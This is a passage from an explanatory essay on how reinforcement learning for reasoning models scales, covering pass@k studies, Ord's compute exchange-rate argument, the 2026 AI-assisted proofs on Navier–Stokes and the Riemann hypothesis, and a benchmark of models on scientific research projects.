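Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends partly on details of the training program. The copy of the model that writes the attempts and the copy that learns from them run on different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Using more precise numbers in the final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same model and problems. A different formula for weighting the attempts also raised the ceiling a lot. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

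Some recipes that did better at small budgets did worse at large ones, so when a model levels off, the cause may be the recipe rather than the limit of reinforcement learning. Fixing a numerical mismatch is engineering, which counts as scaling in the loose sense, but someone had to find the mismatch first. A company that had only bought more chips would have levelled off at 0.52.

The other main influence is the base model. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models reached higher ceilings. Shen and colleagues studied the effect of pretraining in more detail, using chess because they could control everything a model learned. They trained networks with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from a chess website, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the networks by reinforcement learning on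 chess puzzles, rewarding a network only if it found every move of the solution.

The lower a model's pretraining loss, the higher it generally scored after reinforcement learning. The correlation between the ranking by loss and the ranking by score was 0.93 when the models received little reinforcement learning and 0.99 when they received 10,000 times as much, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models pretrained on more data also gained more points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

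The evidence about the ceiling itself is weaker. Shen and colleagues could fit the S-shaped curve well enough to estimate the ceiling only for networks with 20 million parameters, and in those networks too, a lower loss went with a higher ceiling. They then repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model, trained on mathematical text and then on mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster, but this model is far smaller than those that solve open problems.

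If the same relation holds for the largest models, it would support Pachocki's view that pretraining produces most of the intelligence that later training draws on. It would also mean that pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other. In the chess experiments, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Starting reinforcement learning early, on a weak base model, was not worthwhile.

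### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord thinks companies have nearly run out of the gains that reinforcement learning can deliver with little compute. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares training a model further with letting it reason for longer. It uses charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, which show scores on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with a hundred times as much compute for reasoning, but only from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times as much for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore added about half as many points per tenfold increase in compute, and going from 20% to 80% with it alone would take about 10,000 times the compute, compared with 100 times for longer reasoning. By Ord's estimate, 10 times more reinforcement learning is worth about the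 same as three times more reasoning.

He checked this in two ways. On OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 together, four tenfold increases in training raised the score from about 26% to 88%, again about 15 points for each increase. He also compared how many reasoning tokens successive models needed to reach the same score. After its tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, o3 needed about a third as many as o1. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on tests of software engineering and science questions. That would fit another tenfold increase, but OpenAI has not published the figure.

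Poor returns mattered little at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it used 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining compute. Once the two use the same amount, as a chart from xAI suggested for its model Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total almost tenfold. Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, after which further gains would require large increases in total compute.

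Ord estimated that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Each such step had taken about 100 times more pretraining. According to two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, that much pretraining is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, so six, or a million times more. Ord calculated that this would take five years of the world's electricity for a company already at Grok 4's scale.

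The estimate multiplies several rough exchange rates, so it is very sensitive to each one. Epoch AI pointed out that Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as steeply with compute as a common older one, although their experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute became twice as effective, it would help as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's factor of a million would fall to a thousand. Epoch AI also complained that the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart had no numbers. Ord later found a version with numbers that confirmed the hundredfold range, but the estimate still relies on a few points from one company.

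Ord had also offered an explanation for the shallower slope. In an earlier essay, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he had calculated that reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does, because each long attempt is graded only once. In *How well does RL scale*, an online discussion of his later essay, a commenter replied that a constant disadvantage of this kind would move the line sideways on a logarithmic chart without making it less steep. The disadvantage would have to grow during training to explain the shallower slope.

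Reinforcement learning probably gains less from extra compute partly because attempts get longer during training. Ord recalled that attempts by DeepSeek's model R1 rose steadily from about 500 tokens at the start of training to about 9,000 by the end. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. That alone would halve the slope of performance plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. Developers could partly fix this by controlling length. A commenter guessed that, with better data as well, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, rather than a million times more. Ord accepted that longer attempts were part of the explanation.

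Another commenter argued, as Epoch AI does, that training can take a model beyond what extra reasoning alone would achieve. Ord answered that most of this benefit still comes through longer reasoning, so companies pay for it again each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost despite its higher price per token.

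The cost of long reasoning matters less for science than for consumer products. Ord doubts that ordinary users would pay much more than $10 a day, but a laboratory pays for a solution once and everyone can then use it. The objection about training costs is more serious for science. Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and the improvement of models since then doesn't show whether he was right about reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's pretraining loss really did fall faster in 2026, which Ord doubts, some of that improvement came from better base models.

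### New abilities or better odds

The curves don't show why scores rise. A model might be learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might be getting more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell the two apart, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

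Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose that a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, however, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.95^128), while the trained model solves only the first.

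Yue and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one case the base model overtook a trained model that had been nearly 30 points ahead with one attempt. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but does not give them new ones.

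With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the correct attempts on the hardest questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had used sound reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hard questions it had answered, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the base model had done so for five of six questions and the trained model for four of six. Guessing does not explain the result, although the AIME sample is tiny. The pattern was similar on programming tests, which are harder to pass by luck.

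However, Yue and colleagues trained their models far less than companies do. One of their programming models had 832 training steps, while Khatri and colleagues ran more than 7,000. The claim that a solution was "already there" also depends on how many attempts one allows, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, since random typing would eventually produce any proof. If training raises a model's chance of finding a solution from one in a billion to one in ten, nobody could in practice have obtained that solution from the base model.

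Later work found that this result doesn't always hold. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem on various tests. Most commonly, and especially in mathematics, training raised the score on one attempt but lowered it on 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes, training raised Qwen's score from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024. If the base model had had a 3.8% chance on every puzzle, it would have solved nearly all of them in 1,024 attempts. It solved about a third, so its chance on the rest must have been extremely small, and training raised some of those chances enough for the model to solve the puzzles within 1,024 attempts.

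According to Cheng and colleagues, both results occur because training changes how often a model chooses each approach. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches in sixteen attempts, but after training it used binary search every time. This change helps on new problems where the favoured approach works, but the model loses problems it could once solve if they need an approach it has almost stopped using. The researchers proved, for a simplified model, that this shift alone can raise or lower the number of problems a model solves in many attempts, even if it never learns a new approach, so an improvement in pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability.

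Shen and colleagues could look more closely by using chess, where they could calculate the probability that a network gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the network's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves. That helps to explain why, in the larger networks, reinforcement learning hardly improved the share of puzzles solved in sixteen attempts, while more pretraining often did. The networks also learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

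The same shifts in approach affect transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but on other subjects the same training often improved one of Qwen and Gemma and made the other worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but did not help in every other subject. It also reversed the effect of training on a set of competition programming problems. Of the versions trained with and without the added problems, one solved more than the base model in 1,024 attempts and the other solved fewer. These were short runs on narrow material, so they don't refute Amodei's claim that Anthropic sees substantial transfer from much broader training, but they do show that improvement in one field is poor evidence of improvement in another.

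### From test scores to scientific work

Applying these curves to experimental science would require changing what both axes measure. The horizontal axis would have to count experiments instead of GPU-hours. If scores still rose in a straight line, each further gain of the same size would need ten times as many experiments. The hypothetical laboratory that took 19 years to grade a million attempts would need 190 years to grade ten million.

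A better base model could help more in a field where feedback is scarce than in mathematics. Suppose that each tenfold increase in attempts adds 10 points. A gain of 20 points then takes a hundred times as many attempts, but if better pretraining doubled the slope to 20 points per tenfold increase, it would take only ten times as many. Shen and colleagues found that more pretraining made the slope steeper, although only in chess and in one small model for mathematics. This is perhaps the best reason in these measurements to expect more compute to help slow sciences even where feedback stays scarce.

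The vertical axis is an average over many problems with known answers, whereas a research question comes up once. A rise from 40% to 60% on an exam is a poor guide to whether a model will solve an open problem on which each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance. Only one attempt has to succeed, and a company with a proof checker can run thousands, so a model that no longer tries a rarely used approach may miss the proof. In a laboratory where every attempt takes a week, success on the first few attempts matters more, and that is what reinforcement learning improves most consistently. The loss of range that Yue and colleagues found should therefore do more harm in mathematics than in, say, materials science, as long as the model would still suggest the material the laboratory wants.

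Performance on whole research projects may not follow a smooth curve that can be extrapolated. Projects require many skills in sequence, more like Craftax than an exam, and Zheng and colleagues could forecast progress in Craftax only after they replaced the score with comparisons between agents. The same could work for research, since reviewers can often say which of two projects is better even when neither has a correct answer. The forecast's accuracy would depend on the reviewers' judgments, which they would have to make without waiting decades to see what came of the work.

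## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

Mathematics is the best test so far of what scaling can do where results are easy to check. A program can check a finished proof, one success among thousands of attempts is enough, and the work doesn't have to wait for experiments. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic solved some of the most famous open problems under these conditions. How they did it affects what the results imply for other sciences. A better model could help a chemist as much as a mathematician, but thousands of unsupervised attempts are useful only where there is a way to identify the successful one. A proof that needed a mathematician's ideas is also weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

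### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous instead of tracking its molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists to forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody could prove whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always keeps moving smoothly, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, or blowup. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing them at a blowup.

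On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that a blowup can happen. The fluid begins at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. It shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite. An infinitely strong force would make a blowup trivial, so the proof has to keep the force mild. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity must become enormous and still cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

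On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard an exaggerated rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, and its benchmark scores were far above those of earlier models, so they responded to the rumour by trying it on every Millennium problem still open and a few other problems. They gave the agents a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code, and divided them into groups whose members could message one another. They told some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down.

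The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that Euler solutions can blow up without any outside force. This surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the others, gave them the Euler proof, and switched to a newer version of the model when one became available. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings and share them between groups.

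A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this help found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, the researchers decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes less than two days before the agents solved it.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million each. The whole effort used 300 billion, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run. The other 170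 billion tokens went to the rest of the effort, from which OpenAI announced no other Millennium solution.

OpenAI's researchers say they gave the agents problem statements and the agents' own results, but no mathematical ideas. However, they chose the problems, including the easier one, saw what its solution implied, reassigned the agents and passed findings around, much as the head of a research group does. People made these decisions in September, although each was fairly easy and a program could probably have made some of them.

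Ideas from other mathematicians probably mattered too. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method called forcing, which uses the outside force to cause a blowup. Most specialists had thought this term unimportant and left it out. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year using language models to help extend this method. On 15 August they proved a blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* reports that Terence Tao thought their method was in principle not so far from a blowup for Navier–Stokes.

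Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing after hearing about this work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before the pair published, although it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute matters more for credit than for what scaling can do, because even without any private information, the agents could search a copy of the internet for earlier work on forcing.

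Many experts state the problem without an outside force, so some may feel that OpenAI solved it through a loophole. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced an AI-assisted proof of a blowup with no outside force. *Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?* (2026), a Turkish report, describes the proof as an unpolished draft and says that the pair had not yet published a numerical certificate that would confirm the result.

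### The Riemann hypothesis: a mathematician and a model

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the points where a particular function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they can be. Alpöge found a proof with Claude, Anthropic's model, and released it on the same day as the Navier–Stokes draft. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean because a written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages.

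No person could check that much code. Lean leaves the checking to a small program called the kernel, which tests each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A kernel can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community confirmed the next day that it does, and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions. Mathematics, too, needs some human judgement to set up the check, but that took a day here.

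Alpöge supplied more of the mathematics than OpenAI's researchers had. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof, which settled a comparable question in an easier setting that behaves much like the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof depends on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

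By this account, a person chose the starting point and found the main replacement idea, and the model did much of the rest, including steps the person could not have done. The account comes from Alpöge alone, and neither he nor Anthropic seems to have published how much compute or how many agents the work used.

Earlier attempts had fallen short. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the same function. OpenAI's agents worked on the hypothesis in September until the researchers moved them to Navier–Stokes, and in October OpenAI published a proof of a weaker version. This suggests that Alpöge's idea mattered a lot. The comparison is rough, though, because the models were improving from month to month, and he and Claude worked for about six weeks, compared with OpenAI's 88 hours.

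### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 groups of problems, all produced by one internal model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told the model to solve the problem even if it was open. The average solution took about as much compute as three hours' use of the company's best public service. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems tried.

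The results included methods that are, in theory, faster for multiplying matrices and large whole numbers. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, had hoped that AI might prove something close enough to the Riemann hypothesis to establish many of its consequences. The weaker version in the October release does part of this by showing that the zeros keep a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, which is enough for many applications.

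OpenAI did not list the problems that the model failed to solve, published the model's internal reasoning for only ten results, and supplied Lean code for only 127 of the solved problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it also withheld the prompts and the compute used for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 are a small share of the 722, but outsiders had only just started reading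 them.

Smaller sets of results earlier in the year had also been cheap. Finding the ten solutions in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, would have cost about $2,000 in tokens at public prices, or $200 each. Navier–Stokes cost about 30,000 times as much by Willison's prices. People and the model prepared the ten manuscripts together, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs itself.

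The year's first famous result came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had proposed that among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can never be much larger than n. The model found arrangements with far more. OpenAI described the model's work as autonomous. Kucharski reports in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

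In July Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. One can check a counterexample in minutes by calculating the map's determinant and confirming that two given points land in the same place. But Tao pointed out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

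Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample in a second proof checker. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Alpöge announced it in a short social media post, and it is hard to tell from the post how much compute or guidance the work took.

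The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The question is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. The two companies released their proofs on the same day, so probably neither proof depended on one person's rare insight, although the second company may have known that the first had succeeded.

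### What the successes owe to each cause

Nobody has published the comparison that would separate the causes, so the evidence is indirect. For Navier–Stokes, the comparison would require running an older model with the same 10,000 agents, and running the new model with the same number of tokens but no messages between agents.

The October results are the best evidence for a better model, because OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single agent. The average of three hours is little inference compute, but it leaves out the failures. If the unsuccessful attempts also took three hours each, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 for every group of problems solved. That is still very little compared with Navier–Stokes, where 10,000 agents would have used 12,000 hours in just over an hour.

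Early in the year, OpenAI had seen the effect of further training more directly when it worked on First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had written to test AI. The model solved more of them as its training continued. But experts gave it feedback during the effort, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

Solving Navier–Stokes probably took much more than a better model, since OpenAI would probably not have spent millions of dollars on a problem that one agent could solve quickly. It is unclear whether the agents needed to cooperate or whether the company only needed a very large number of attempts. About 100 agents produced the Euler proof together, and the larger group then started from it, which suggests that cooperation helped. OpenAI has not said how many separate groups failed, or whether the groups that shared findings did better than those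 that worked alone.

Models can also improve for reasons other than scale. OpenAI has not said how it trained the model that it started on 28 August. Four days is far too short to pretrain a leading model from scratch, so the company probably began with an existing base model, and some of the gain could have come from reinforcement learning. Pachocki's figures suggest that pretraining mattered too, because solutions to open problems first appeared as the base models' prediction error fell. Outsiders would not know if the company had also used a new method. The proofs show that current methods, whatever they include, work very well in mathematics, but not that a company would have produced them by only scaling up its 2024 methods.

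Some of the results also draw heavily on existing literature. Scientific American reports that Astra's key step in one August result combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of those papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In the case of an Erdős problem that an amateur solved with GPT-5.4 Pro, Tao thought the people who had tried it before had all taken a slight wrong turn at the first step. A system trained on much of the literature that can keep trying problems can find many such overlooked approaches. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University has pointed out that a 1% success rate on 1,000 problems would mean ten good papers a year. This kind of success depends more on breadth and persistence than on deep insight, but so does a good deal of ordinary research by people.

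### Questions, concepts and understanding

Toby Ord finished *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result. In it, he gave a reason to expect that AI would learn to prove theorems long before it learned to ask the right questions. Ord wrote that nobody has a good benchmark for asking the right questions, so developers have neither the data nor a verifiable reward to train that skill. A model would learn it only as a side effect of pretraining on mathematical texts or of learning to prove things, which he did not rule out.

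He also argued that proof alone has diminishing returns. After a few decades, mathematicians have proved most of the theorems in a field that are both deep and approachable, and then they need a new field. Before the 17th century, mathematicians had no concept of probability, expectation or variance, so they could not state the questions that probability theory answers. On this view, a system that only proves theorems would eventually run out of good questions that people have asked. The October release shows no sign of that yet, but people wrote every problem in it.

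Ono made a similar point in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview from before the proofs of 2026. He thinks mathematicians will never be obsolete, because AI does not know how to generate good questions, and he said it would be a profound moment if that changed. To solve a hard problem, a mathematician usually asks perhaps 30 intermediate questions over 20 or 30 years, each a small step that might shed light on the next.

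In the Navier–Stokes case, the unforced Euler problem was one of Ono's small steps. OpenAI's researchers chose it, although it was an obvious choice for anyone in the field. The agents must also have set themselves a great many smaller questions in the 2.7 million messages they exchanged. Questions like these can be tested by whether they help to finish the proof. Ord's argument applies in full to questions that open a subject, which have no such test.

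Ono's own research counts against the strongest form of his claim. He and his colleagues proved that certain expressions from partition theory, which studies the ways to split a whole number into smaller ones, pick out exactly the prime numbers. A computer program gave them the first hints of these formulas by finding a pattern, and people recognised that the resulting conjecture mattered.

Grant Sanderson made a different distinction when he talked to Patel in June, between connecting two existing bodies of ideas and building a new one, which he called a mountain. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connected elliptic curves with modular forms, but mathematicians had to build both mountains before anyone could ask how they were related. A system that knows every field should be good at finding connections, because it would not need specialists to talk to each other. Sanderson gave the example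 of a chance conversation in which the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised a number theorist's formula about the zeros of Riemann's function, because the same formula describes the energy levels of atomic nuclei.

He named the Riemann hypothesis as a test. A proof that relied on a new connection would fit what models already do well in mathematics, but one that required a new type of mathematics would need a different skill. Tao had told Patel in March that mathematicians prize the problem because they expect a proof to need one or the other, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

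From what mathematicians know so far, the proof looks more like a connection between existing ideas than a new idea. It carries over a strategy that had worked in a neighbouring subject since 1969, and the transformations in its chain belong to an established theory. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile compared it to a Rosetta Stone because it would complete partial links between branches of mathematics. This assessment could change. According to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026), Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he didn't think any human had been close to finding this proof and that simpler ways would turn up. Mathematicians who work through the parts that Claude wrote may find a new idea that deserves a name.

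Many mathematicians object that such solutions arrive without understanding. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao used Navier–Stokes to illustrate how AI could damage a field. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces his example, in which a company with enormous compute runs the whole search in private, and the problem is technically solved but mathematics gains almost nothing. After the announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read one of the October papers on a favourite problem and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

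Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study had gone further in July, questioning in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He compared research to telling a story that will interest colleagues, with proofs as part of its grammar. Kontorovich gave Euclid's parallel postulate as an example. Whether it follows from the other four seems a useless question, but over 2,000 years it led to the curved geometry that Einstein used. A proof checker in antiquity could have judged whether an answer was correct, but not whether the question was worth asking.

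Patel replied to Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem without asking deep questions or opening new fields. That reply holds for problems that people have already posed. The sceptics have also made poor predictions. Tao, for example, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Experts who were that wrong about proofs may also be wrong about whether AI can ask deep questions, but Ord's reason for doubt, the missing reward, did not apply to proofs.

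Several cases from 2026 come close to the kind of contribution that sceptics say is missing:

- GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for a quantity that describes how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, interact. An internal model then proved it and the physicists verified the proof, OpenAI reports. This is a real conjecture by an AI, but in a collaboration with physicists on a quantity of established interest.
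- The new result that Claude found in August was an unintended by-product of its attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. The paper, which names Claude as its author, credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Even so, the model ended up answering a worthwhile question that nobody had put to it.
- A week after the unit distance result, mathematicians used the techniques from the AI's solution to settle the sum-product problem, which Kontorovich described as completely unrelated. He called this the most interesting part of the story.

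The unit distance case is the most important of the three because the AI's idea was fruitful in the way Tao and Ord care about: other people used it to solve a different problem. But the idea was a technique rather than a new concept or question, and it was people who noticed where else it applied. None of the three opened a field, though that would take years to recognise.

The proofs of 2026 therefore show that AI can answer questions people pose, including some of the hardest in mathematics. They partly show that it can carry out a long project towards a fixed aim. Agents divided up and finished work that would have taken people months or years, but people chose when to change direction. The evidence that AI can choose which questions to pursue is limited to one by-product and a few conjectures within established topics. There is so far no clear case of AI inventing a concept, although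 someone may still find one in the 17 million lines.

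## How models do in the experimental sciences and in whole research projects

Most of the famous results of 2026 came from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Chemists and biologists usually have to run an experiment to check theirs, and there is much less evidence about how well models do in their fields. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark based on research projects that working scientists cared about.

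### A benchmark made from research projects

Panels of experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose the projects and split each one into recurring tasks, called scenarios. In a project to find new ways of making the malaria drug artemisinin, for example, a chemist has to predict the products of reactions and work out the structure of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which record how atomic nuclei in a sample respond to radio waves. The benchmark tests models on both single questions and whole projects. The 1,125 questions come from 43 scenarios and have answers that a program can mark. In each of the eight projects, a model proposes a hypothesis, gets a result back from a simulation or calculation, and uses it to make a better proposal.

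The researchers tested ten models, all now more than a year old: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and the chat version of GPT-5 from OpenAI, two Claude models from Anthropic, two Grok models from xAI, and V3.1 and R1 from DeepSeek. The best model in each field answered 75% of questions correctly in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions. Scores also varied a lot within a field. GPT-5 got 85% on planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones, but only 23% (about seven of 31 questions) on working out structures from NMR spectra.

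Song and colleagues found that longer reasoning and larger models brought diminishing returns. Some reasoning helped a lot. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length, did better in all four fields than V3.1, which has the same base model but doesn't reason at length. On one task, judging whether a molecule meets a rule of thumb for drugs that people can swallow, reasoning raised the score from 65% to 100%. But raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high barely changed its scores in biology (70% to 69%), materials science (74% to 75%) and physics (58% to 60%). Its chemistry score rose from 53% to 60%, which looks like a real gain, though with 276 questions some of it could be chance.

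Newer models hardly improved on older ones either. GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3 overall, and clearly worse in eight scenarios. The chat version of GPT-5, which doesn't reason at length, barely beat GPT-4o, and Song and colleagues inferred that base models had stopped getting better at this kind of work over 18 months. But if SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, the comparison included no new base model and is no evidence about pretraining. It is better evidence that OpenAI's reinforcement learning in that period, which greatly improved the models' mathematics and coding, helped only a little in chemistry and biology. Within the GPT-5 family, larger versions still did better in every field.

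Four leading models from different companies also did well and badly in the same scenarios, and on the hardest questions they often gave the same wrong answer. Song and colleagues think similar training data is the likely cause, so taking a vote among several companies' models would help little. They collected 86 of the hardest questions, two from each scenario, and the standard models all scored below 12% on them. GPT-5 pro, which costs about 12 times as much as GPT-5, did clearly better and solved nine that every other model missed. Some of that lead comes from the researchers picking questions that the other leading models got wrong. Even so, the result suggests that a large increase in inference compute can help with hard questions when a small one does not.

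Models' results on whole projects were only loosely related to their results on questions. In one project, the model had to search 1.37 million possible metal compounds for the one with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. GPT-5, R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best compound within 100 suggestions, although none of them was good at questions about the properties of such compounds. Song and colleagues conclude that noticing which direction looks promising matters more here than exact knowledge. The opposite happened when models planned how to make a molecule. Models that answered questions about single reactions well failed to put together valid multi-step routes. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, did best on this project, but no model beat older specialised software.

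A computer program scored every suggestion in these projects, so they test scientific work without the slow step of physical experiments. The search for compounds is still relevant to a laboratory, because a well-funded group could afford to make and measure 100 suggested compounds, though not a million.

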